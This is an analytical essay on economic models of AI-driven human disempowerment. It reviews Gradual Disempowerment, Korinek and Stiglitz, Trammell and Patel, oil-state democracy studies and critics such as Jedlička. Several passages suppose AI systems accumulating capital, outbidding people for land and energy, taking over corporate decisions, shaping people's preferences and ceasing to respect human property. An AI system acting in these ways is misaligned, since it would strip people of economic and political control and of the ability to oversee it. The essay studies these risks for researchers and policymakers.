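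*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that a government that lives on taxes from workers has a selfish reason to provide schools, hospitals and reliable courts, because a productive population pays more tax. A government or company that lives on income from AI doesn't have that reason. The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of some states with large resource revenues to neglect their citizens. Drago and Laine want to prevent AI catastrophes without concentrating power, spread AI capabilities widely, and strengthen democratic institutions before workers lose their leverage.

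Developing only technology that keeps workers necessary could preserve that leverage. Trammell and Patel consider this hopeless in the long run, because replacing workers becomes more profitable as wages rise. Korinek and Lockwood expect attempts to steer technology in workers' favour to become ineffective once labour has lost most of its value.

### Power without work

Trammell and Patel reply that power can come from being "sufficient for destruction" as well as from being necessary for production. AI may make it easier for small groups to do enormous damage, for instance with engineered viruses. They think that, with some imagination, a society could give ordinary people enough of this power to demand a say in its laws, but not enough to destroy the society.

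A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* objected, in a comment on the essay, that a virus threatens people far more than it threatens a state that runs on machines. Such a state might also see a large, free population as a danger and try to shrink or confine it. The objection is convincing, because a strike works as a political weapon when workers can stop for a day, target one employer and go back once they have a deal. A threat to release a virus can't be scaled down like that, and it gives every government a reason to watch its citizens more closely.

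Trammell and Patel's claim that redistribution becomes easier is more persuasive, although it applies only while democracy lasts. Robots don't work less when taxes rise, and many people regard inherited wealth as less deserved than wages, so voters may support higher taxes on it.

Growth also makes a given standard of living cheaper to guarantee. If the mean income rises to 20 times its old level, giving everyone the old mean takes 5% of all income. At 1,000 times, it takes 0.1%, unless land or energy has become much more expensive. The owners of capital could prevent absolute poverty out of mild goodwill, and the poor would need little leverage to persuade them. The poor would need far more leverage to keep a fifth of all income or to decide how the economy uses its capital.

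### What oil has done to democracy

Oil states offer a rough test of these arguments. A government with large oil fields can fund itself with revenue from wells that only a few thousand people operate, so it depends less on everyone else's work and taxes.

Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that exported more oil and other fuels relative to the size of their economies were less democratic five years later. Ross controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD group of mostly rich countries, and how democratic each country had been before. He estimated that oil alone took about 1.5 points off the democracy score, on a ten-point scale, of a country as dependent on it as Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995. The effect also appeared outside the Middle East, and other minerals had a similar effect.

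Ross found some support for three explanations. Governments with oil revenue can keep taxes low and buy support. They can also spend more on their security forces. And oil can make a country rich without moving its people into the industrial and service jobs in which they become educated and organised. The third explanation is closest to the argument about workers' leverage.

Comparisons between countries can mislead, however. Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil, and a weak, undemocratic state may depend on oil because it failed to build other industries. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) therefore used data going back as far as 1800 to test whether individual countries became less democratic over time as they came to rely more on oil or minerals. It also compared resource producers with neighbours that had few resources, to estimate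 how the producers would have developed otherwise. It found no general tendency for resources to promote dictatorship, and many of the results weakly suggested the opposite.

Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that treating the long period as a whole obscures a break in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies controlled most oil production in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Then many governments nationalised their oil industries while prices soared. When Andersen and Ross allowed oil's effect to vary over time in Haber and Menaldo's data, they found that oil had hindered transitions to democracy only since the 1970s.

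Other studies also link oil to less democracy. Kevin Tsui's *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011) used the size and timing of oil discoveries, which depend less on politics than exports do. Tsui estimated that finding 100 billion barrels, roughly Iraq's original endowment, leaves a country almost 20 percentage points less democratic after three decades than its earlier trend would imply. Anar Ahmadov's *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (2014) combined the results of 29 studies and found a negative relationship between oil and democracy overall, but one that varied considerably by region.

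It is less clear that oil protects dictators by weakening ordinary citizens. In *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival*, Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes (2015) distinguished dictatorships replaced by democracy from those replaced by another dictatorship. They found that, within countries, increases in oil income protected rulers mainly against rival autocratic groups. They suggest that military spending may deter coups. If oil mainly protects rulers from these rivals, oil states are better evidence about struggles within elites than about workers' leverage.

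Together, these studies make it likely that oil income has helped authoritarian rulers stay in power since the 1970s. The evidence that oil income destroys established democracies is much weaker.

### Norway and Alaska

Norway had been a democracy for decades when oil production began in 1971. The state takes most of the profit through taxes and its own stakes in the fields, and saves much of it in a fund that invests abroad. By convention, governments spend about 3% of the fund's value a year, which is its expected long-run return after inflation. The central bank manages the fund under rules that elected politicians set. Citizens don't own individual shares or receive dividends, but they benefit through public services and can vote out the government that decides how to spend the money.

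Norway has remained a democracy while receiving enormous resource income. But its workers still have leverage, because most adults have jobs, many belong to trade unions, and taxes pay for most public spending. Norway's experience is therefore not evidence that democracy can survive without that leverage.

Alaska has paid nearly every resident an equal yearly dividend since 1982. The money comes from a fund, created by a constitutional amendment in 1976, that receives at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend during a budget crisis, which cut the payment to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the following year. The constitution protects the fund's principal, but the legislature has to approve the dividend each year.

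Alaskans have an equal claim to a payment but don't individually own any of the fund behind it. Under universal basic capital with personal shares, a governor couldn't have cut the payment with a veto. A legislature could still have changed the law, so personal ownership makes a reversal harder but not impossible. Alaskans can also vote for politicians who promise larger dividends, and many have done so.

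### How far the comparison with oil carries

The example of oil states understates the problem in one respect, because even the richest of them need people as soldiers, officials, doctors and builders. They also depend on foreign customers and technology. A government with fully automated services and security forces would need its population much less than any oil state does.

The smaller Gulf monarchies come closest to being states that do not depend on their citizens' work. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, roughly nine out of ten residents are foreigners, who do nearly all the private-sector work. Citizens have little say in government but still receive secure public jobs and generous services, which shows that a state can treat people well without needing their work or giving them control.

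The foreign workers in these countries also show that the leverage argument is incomplete. The economy would stop without them, yet they can't vote and have little political power, because employers can replace individual workers and the state can deport them. Being necessary for production gives people power only if they can also organise and are hard to replace.

In another respect, the comparison with oil states may overstate the danger. Since the 1970s, most oil income in developing countries has gone straight to the state. Income from AI would go first to private companies, at least in the United States, and the government would have to tax them. Andersen and Ross's result suggests that this difference matters, since the harm to democracy appeared only after governments took control of oil profits. But private ownership would not restore workers' leverage. A government that depended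 on a few AI companies for most of its revenue would have to bargain with whoever ran them.

The starting point also differs. Oil seems to help existing autocrats more than it harms established democracies, and several of the countries that lead in AI are established democracies. Their voters could set up public funds, broad ownership and limits on automated police while they still have leverage as workers. But Acemoglu and Robinson's problem of trust would return once the state no longer needs workers. Each of these arrangements is a promise about the future, and keeping it would then depend on institutions that officials, companies or AI systems might have the power to change.

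## Gradual disempowerment: which economic claims are borrowed and which are added

Kulveit and colleagues treat workers' leverage over governments as one case of a wider dependence on people. In their account, the economy also serves people because it depends on their work and spending. In the United States, consumer spending equals about 70% of output and workers earn about 60% of output, so people both do the work and buy the product in most transactions. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for money, and can pay for it because somebody else pays for that person's work. If AI does all the work, the coffee may still reach the shop, but the customer has no wage to buy it with.

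The table lists the economic claims in the gradual disempowerment argument. "Derived" means the claim follows from growth models' assumptions about technology and competition. "Ownership" means the claim also needs an assumption about who owns capital or land. "Added" means the claim goes beyond what growth models derive.

| Claim | Status | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces nearly all human labour | Assumed, as in most growth models | AI can do the work at a competitive cost |
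| The labour share tends to zero | Derived | Output keeps growing faster than total wages |
| Output grows strongly | Derived | Machines can multiply without running short of land or energy |
| Households lose purchasing power without unprecedented redistribution | Ownership | Most households own little capital |
| AI systems command more of the economy's resources | Ownership | AI systems keep income and reinvest it |
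| AI systems make more of the decisions | Added | Firms that keep people in charge fall behind |
| AI systems outbid people for land and energy | Ownership | AI systems have their own income, and people don't hold enough land and energy |
| Markets stop supplying some necessities | Added | Serving people no longer pays |
| Economic power reshapes states and culture | Added | Those who gain from AI can buy influence |
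| The loss is irreversible | Added | Nobody can later take the resources or decisions back |

### What the paper takes from economics

Kulveit and colleagues cite little growth theory. They cite Nicholas Kaldor's 1961 work for the observation that the labour share is stable, and Korinek and Suh, whose simulations inspired the paper's graph of wages that rise and then collapse. They don't cite the main papers on explosive growth: Aghion, Jones and Jones; Erdil and Besiroglu; and Trammell and Korinek's surveys.

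Most of the economics comes from Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, a working paper that became a book chapter in 2018. Its central model adds machine workers M to human workers H:

Y = F(K, H + M)

K is ordinary capital, such as buildings and tools. In the short run, an additional machine worker earns what it adds to output, but it also makes labour less scarce and ordinary capital scarcer. Suppose output is the square root of K × (H + M), with 100 units of capital (K), 100 people (H) and no machine workers (M). Output is 100, and workers and capital owners each receive half. Adding one machine worker raises output by about 0.50, and the machine worker earns about that much. Human workers lose about 0.25 in total, and the owners of ordinary capital gain about 0.25.

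In the long run, investors also build more ordinary capital. In the simplest case, K grows in proportion to H + M, so the wage is unchanged while the labour share goes to zero. This is an AK economy, with steady growth. Korinek and Stiglitz use "singularity" to mean the point at which it becomes worthwhile for machines to start fully replacing human workers, not the point at which output becomes infinite.

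They conclude that technological progress could make everyone better off if the winners compensated the losers at a low enough cost. They leave the politics of compensation outside the paper, but remark that innovators who grow rich may use their money and influence to resist redistribution, and may stop supporting public education once machines are smart enough to replace educated workers. Kulveit and colleagues make this a central part of their argument.

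### Slow growth would be enough

Kulveit and colleagues expect the milder version of disempowerment to come with strong growth, and this apparent prosperity could hide the shift in economic power. Their argument requires machines to keep accumulating, but it doesn't require explosive growth.

In the earlier example of machines that build machines, the labour share falls to 1% when output reaches 60 times its starting level. This takes about 29 years if output grows by 15% a year and more than 200 years if it grows by 2%. If wages collapse, as in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, the share falls sooner.

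The same applies to an AI-owned share of capital. In the earlier AK example with a 30% return, AI systems that start with 1% of the capital catch up with people after 25.5 years. With a 5% return, and with people still saving 40% of their income and AI systems saving all of theirs, catching up takes about 153 years. In both cases, people are by then 21 times as rich as they were at the start.

AI systems could take over decisions even if the economy did not grow. A retailer with constant sales could let an AI system choose its suppliers, set its prices and decide whom to hire.

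Faster growth mainly gives people less time to respond. A country that votes every four years would hold about six elections in 25 years and 38 in 153 years. Explosive growth is therefore a reason for urgency, but someone who doubts it will happen can still accept the rest of the argument.

### From a lower labour share to poorer households

Kulveit and colleagues infer that, without unprecedented redistribution, a falling labour share reduces households' purchasing power because people lose their main source of income. This doesn't follow in general, because wages can rise while their share of output falls, as in the CES example, and households can receive capital income. On the paper's own figures, workers already earn only 60 dollars for every 70 that consumers spend. Even if workers paid no tax and saved nothing, a seventh of consumer spending would have to come from other sources.

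Later in the paper, in their account of relative disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues accept that people may benefit from growth through capital ownership, government transfers or a universal basic income. The claim about purchasing power then applies to people who have none of these, which could be a large group, since many Americans own no stock. It would apply to humanity as a whole only if something other than people ended up with the capital.

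"Gradual Disempowerment" also cites a 2025 essay by Millidge, who argues that owning capital isn't enough to keep power when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocracy was in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began, but it lost power to entrepreneurs without having its land confiscated. Suppose landowners start with 90% of a country's wealth and factory owners with the other 10%. If the landowners' wealth grows by 3% a year and the factory owners' by 8%, compounded continuously, the two groups are equally rich after about 44 years.

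The aristocrats could have bought shares in factories, and some did. Today's capital owners can diversify far more easily through funds that hold thousands of companies. The example is most relevant to people whose wealth is mainly in their homes, or to a future in which the fastest-growing assets are not for sale. Trammell and Patel worry about both, but they expect other people to own the fastest-growing assets.

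### Land, energy and the property assumption

The most alarming economic claim in "Gradual Disempowerment" is that people could become unable to afford necessities in an economy that looks rich. In the last part of their paper, Korinek and Stiglitz had already described how this might happen if people did not or could not assert ownership over highly intelligent AI systems.

Their answer adapts Thomas Malthus's theory that population grows until resources run short. In their version, people and AI systems both use goods to produce more of their own kind. The amount of food and housing needed for another person changes slowly, but the amount of energy, silicon and aluminium needed for a given level of computing ability has fallen exponentially. AI systems also become better than people at producing things. They can therefore multiply faster than people and pay more for whatever is scarce.

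At first, people gain from trade, because the AI systems mostly use materials such as silicon that matter little to people. Later, the systems compete for land and energy, and prices rise beyond what people can pay. The human population can fall without anyone starving if many couples decide they can't afford the space and education they want for their children.

Scarce land can push wages down even when people own all the machines, but in that case some people receive the rent. If AI systems also receive rent, humanity as a whole can lose.

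But people start out owning land and energy sources. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that they could keep using these, whatever the price, if the law stopped them from selling. Without such a law, many would probably sell, because AI systems could offer more than other people could and people may be less patient than AI systems. Suppose a family sells its field, invests the proceeds at 30% a year and spends 60% of the return. The investment then grows by 12% a year. If land prices rise by 25% a year, the family could buy back only a third of the field after ten years.

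Korinek and Stiglitz compare a ban on such sales to creating a human reservation in an AI-dominated world. They suggest two alternatives: permanent rights to use energy, or an income that rises with the prices of scarce resources.

All of these measures assume that AI systems respect people's property, as Korinek and Stiglitz say in a footnote. They expect people to be able to assert ownership while AI systems are only somewhat more intelligent than people, for instance by threatening to switch off the systems' computers. If the gap becomes very large, they think people would be like two-year-olds trying to enforce property rights against adults.

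Kulveit and colleagues add that markets might stop producing some things that people need. If human spending were a tiny part of the economy, firms might prefer to serve AI systems, and supply chains for human goods could decay. But firms care about the size of a market, not its share of the economy. If the economy grows a thousandfold and people's share of spending falls to 1%, people still spend about 14 times as much as consumers do now. A bakery that made a profit before can still make one, unless flour, energy or land has become much more expensive. The supply-chain claim therefore depends mostly on the claim about scarce resources. It could also hold without scarcity where production needs a very large scale, because a shrinking human population might buy too little of a specialised medicine to keep its factory open.

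### How decisions might move to AI systems

The claim about decisions has no counterpart in the growth models covered earlier, which assume that owners decide or that firms automatically maximise profit. Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why firms would hand decisions to AI. An AI system can work continuously, and a firm can copy it instead of training another employee for years. Once AI makes better and faster decisions about investment and supplies, waiting for human approval puts a firm at a disadvantage. People may be unable to check every decision if there are too many and they depend on one another.

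The strength of this pressure depends on the market. Suppose two firms start at the same size, and one grows by 12% a year while the other grows by 10% because people review its decisions. After 35 years, the first firm is about twice as large as the second, but the second has still grown nearly thirtyfold. People would control a smaller share of the economy without being driven out of it. If competition instead pushed prices below the slower firm's costs, that firm would have to change or close. Kulveit and colleagues think firms could become uncompetitive in this way, but they don't estimate how much human oversight costs or in which industries it would put firms out of business.

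"Gradual Disempowerment" also predicts that the law will favour AI. Employers pay social contributions for workers and have to follow rules on minimum wages and safety, but they face few equivalent costs when they use AI. If a worker costs a firm 100, including 30 in taxes and contributions, and a machine costs 80, the firm buys the machine, even though the worker would cost only 70 without the taxes and contributions. This gap would speed up automation even where machines are not more efficient. Governments could close it by taxing labour less or machines more.

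The expectation that AI will replace workers could also help bring that about, even if the forecast would otherwise have been wrong. People have little reason to spend ten years learning a profession that AI may take over in five, and firms have little reason to train them. Fewer people then have the skill, which makes AI more necessary.

Consumers might also delegate their choices. If an AI assistant chooses someone's insurance, groceries and holidays, the statistics still count that person's spending as human demand, but whether it reflects what the person wants depends on the assistant. The paper lists boycotts, strikes, donations and the choice of an employer as ways people now deliberately steer the economy, and all of them require people to have money or do work that somebody needs.

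### Are the models asking the right questions?

In February 2026, *Gradual Disempowerment*'s first author published an essay criticising economic models of the world after AGI. He argues that the mathematics is usually correct, but that the conclusions depend mostly on the choice of assumptions. In his view, economists often carry over assumptions that were safe in a human economy and don't mention them because they seem obvious. He gives Trammell and Patel's forecast as an example.

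Secure property is one of these assumptions. Much modern property is an entry in a database that a state or company maintains, and it is worth something only as long as somebody with enough power enforces it. If owners had a 10% chance of losing their claims each decade, the claims would have a 35% chance of surviving one century and about a 4% chance of surviving three. In Trammell and Patel's example of unequal saving, the patient saver needs nearly three centuries to own 99% of everything.

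Another assumption is that only people consume. If AI systems own capital and spend income on their own goals, the essay suggests counting this spending as consumption. The spending can also change the forecast. In the AK example with a 30% return, AI systems that reinvest all their income catch up with people in 25.5 years. If they spend 30% of their income, they take 51 years, and if they spend more than 60%, their share shrinks.

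Economic models also treat people's preferences as given. The essay compares people among much more capable AI systems to five-year-olds, whose parents can change what the children want by persuading them or showing them something new. If an AI adviser could change a household's preferences in the same way, the household might freely choose its saving rate and still not be in control of it.

The distinction between capital and labour may also stop making sense, because AI systems can multiply like machines, learn and make decisions like workers, and might belong to people or to themselves. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model of digital workers, the labour share could be 70% or 6%, depending on whether AI counts as labour. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of output as a third category. This would avoid having to classify AI as labour or capital, but it would not show who receives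 the income.

Economists assume that they can count the competitors in a market. If copies of one AI system ran every firm in an industry, the firms might not compete for workers. Wages could then fall below workers' marginal product, so even the standard result for factor shares depends on this assumption.

The essay's main questions are whether AI systems are agents, whether they consume, whether they own capital and what system of government goes with the economy. The models give different answers:

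| Model | Do AI systems pursue their own goals? | Do they consume? | Do they own capital? | Who protects or taxes property? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh | No | No | No, one household owns everything | Not modelled |
| Restrepo | No | No | Owners not specified | Not modelled |
| Trammell and Patel | No, they advise investors | No | No | Stable states that could tax capital |
| Growiec and colleagues, dual economy | Yes | Not specified | Yes | AI systems respect human property for as long as the scenario lasts |
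| Korinek and Lockwood, AI-owner case | Yes | Yes | Yes, all of it | A tax authority that people still run |
| Korinek and Stiglitz, final part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Assumed to hold, in a footnote |

The criticism is accurate for the first three rows but less so for the other three, which include AI owners and, in two cases, AI consumption. None of the six explains why AI systems or their controllers would keep obeying property law once they no longer had to.

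### A defence of narrow models

The essay accepts a narrow model of one part of the economy if the economist states the assumptions and says clearly where the model stops applying. Korinek and Stiglitz come close to this standard when they set politics aside and flag the assumption about property. The essay objects when economists present a narrow model's result as a forecast for the world.

Modellers can also reply that many of their results don't depend on the missing parts. Whether people or AI systems own the machines, an economy in which machines build machines can grow quickly, and its labour share falls. One reader of the essay made this point and asked for an example of a conclusion that fails once AI systems consume. The best examples concern welfare. In Korinek and Suh's model, the household grows rich after its wage collapses only because it owns all the machines. If AI systems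 owned them, output would follow much the same path, but the household would be poor.

The essay calculates that if an analysis relies on ten crucial assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right, all ten hold in only 0.6% of cases. This makes the problem look worse than it is, because it treats the assumptions as independent and supposes that one mistake ruins the whole result. Predicting whether the labour share will fall might require only three of the assumptions, which would all hold in about 22% of cases, though predicting whether people will be well off requires many more.

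The essay's stronger point is that the standard argument from comparative advantage assumes the machine's time is limited. According to that argument, people will always have work because even a superior machine should concentrate on what it does best and leave the rest to others. But if a firm can start another copy for a dollar an hour, nobody will pay a person more than that for the same work. An employer might pay even less, because explaining a task to someone who works slowly also costs money.

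Restrepo's model already includes the first half of this reasoning, since wages in the model equal the cost of the compute that would replace a worker. It leaves out the costs of employing people beyond their wages, which could leave people with no job instead of a low-paid one.

### Feedback between the economy, the state and culture

In response to the objection that people would notice the problem and use governments to stop it, *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that influence in one area can be used to gain influence in another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can lobby, donate to politicians and buy media outlets, and the resulting laws and attitudes can make them richer. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence regulation and public opinion. They add that firms with large investments in frontier AI already own most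 of the biggest social media sites.

Using one institution to correct another can also make people more dependent on the first. If the state supports everyone with taxes on AI, it solves the income problem but gains economic leverage over its citizens. They would also have less leverage over the state than taxpaying workers do, a claim that the earlier evidence from oil states partly supports.

This shows that losses can spread, but not that they must become total. Suppose each loss of economic influence causes a political loss half as large, and each political loss causes a further economic loss half as large. An initial economic loss of 10 points then causes a political loss of 5, which causes another economic loss of 2.5, and so on. The economic losses approach a total of about 13.3 points. If each loss instead caused a loss 1.2 times as large in the other area, the losses would keep growing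 until people had no influence left.

A growth explosion depends on a similar condition, which economists have tried to estimate from data on research. Kulveit and colleagues describe the links between the economy, states and culture but don't estimate how strong those links are.

### Would people resist?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that the scenario contains only feedback that reinforces the danger. Jedlička accepts that societal systems influence one another, but thinks Kulveit and colleagues leave out organised resistance and conflict. He thinks a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, as theirs does, would be unusual in the history of disruptive technology.

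English textile workers destroyed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on the use of AI, and other opponents have held hunger strikes or tried to corrupt training data. Jedlička thinks resistance could be stronger than in the past because many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals who may find it easier to organise.

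Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread the same way everywhere. The European Union has stronger labour protections and stricter AI laws than the United States, and China's government has more control over companies and public debate. Relationships between people and AI could therefore end up very different from country to country. Fear of powerful AI might even change how it develops before it arrives. He calls this a social singularity, a sudden change in society set off by the expectation of a technological singularity.

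The paper partly anticipates this objection. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, but they expect AI to help states predict unrest and suppress it with automated forces. They also expect strikes to become less effective when employers can use AI instead of workers. Countries that protect human influence, they warn, may fall behind economically. If one country grows by 12% a year and a more cautious one by 3%, the first economy's size relative to the second grows more than fivefold within 20 years. That would put pressure on the cautious country to follow, although a country doesn't automatically lose the ability to govern itself because its neighbour is larger.

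In the previous example, each loss of 10 points causes a loss of 12 in the other area, so the losses keep growing. If people protest and win back half of every political loss, the economic losses level off at a total of about 36 points. If automated policing lets them win back only a tenth, the losses still keep growing. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing, because resistance is more likely to work while employers and governments still need the people who resist.

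Jedlička's criticism makes a smooth and uniform decline less likely, but a decline with strikes, riots and national differences could still end in disempowerment. He acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking he cites were often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. He also expects many people to depend on the AI industry for their income and to defend it, which would reinforce disempowerment. He allows that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly breaks out.

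### Could people take back what they lost?

Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence "effectively irreversible". They point out that even the worst states and ideologies of the past depended on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A system that runs on machines wouldn't face this limit. This difference explains why a bad situation might last longer than before, but not why it would be permanent. AI systems could break down, come into conflict or change their goals, and so could the people who control them.

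The AK model offers some support for irreversibility that the paper doesn't use. If AI systems reinvest all their income and nobody earns wages, people can't regain a larger share even by saving everything. Their share would rise only if AI systems spent more, or if a tax or other transfer moved capital back to people. The loss would be permanent if people had also lost the political power to arrange such a transfer.

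This conclusion holds only if AI systems own capital. If a few people own it instead, they can spend it, divide it among heirs or give it away, so there is less economic reason to expect the outcome to be permanent.

### A repackaged argument or an unsupported one?

Critics could object that the argument repeats existing economics or that its new parts lack evidence. The first objection is fair for much of the economic section. Seven years earlier, Korinek and Stiglitz had described worker-replacing machines, a vanishing labour share, political resistance to redistribution, and competition for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues openly present their work as a generalisation of earlier research on separate parts of society. Borrowing also helps their case, because the borrowed claims are the ones backed by a formal model.

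The lack of evidence is the more serious problem. The new claims about decisions, political influence and irreversibility matter most for the conclusion that humanity as a whole could lose power. The paper supports them with historical examples and plausible mechanisms, but it doesn't measure how strong those mechanisms are. The claim about decisions is the best supported of the three because it assumes only that firms want to save time and money, and it could hold even if people owned all the capital. The claim about irreversibility is the least supported because it requires several other losses to happen first and nothing to undo them afterward.

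Growth models don't provide evidence against these claims either, because they assume that owners stay in control. Similarly, a scenario that leaves out successful resistance can't show that resistance fails.

Kulveit and colleagues propose several measurements, including the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and how much money these systems spend without supervision. The first would need careful interpretation, because if a board approved all 1,000 of an AI system's proposals in a year, the proposals might have been good, or the directors might have been unable to judge them. Researchers could tell the difference by adding a few deliberately bad proposals and counting how many the board rejected.
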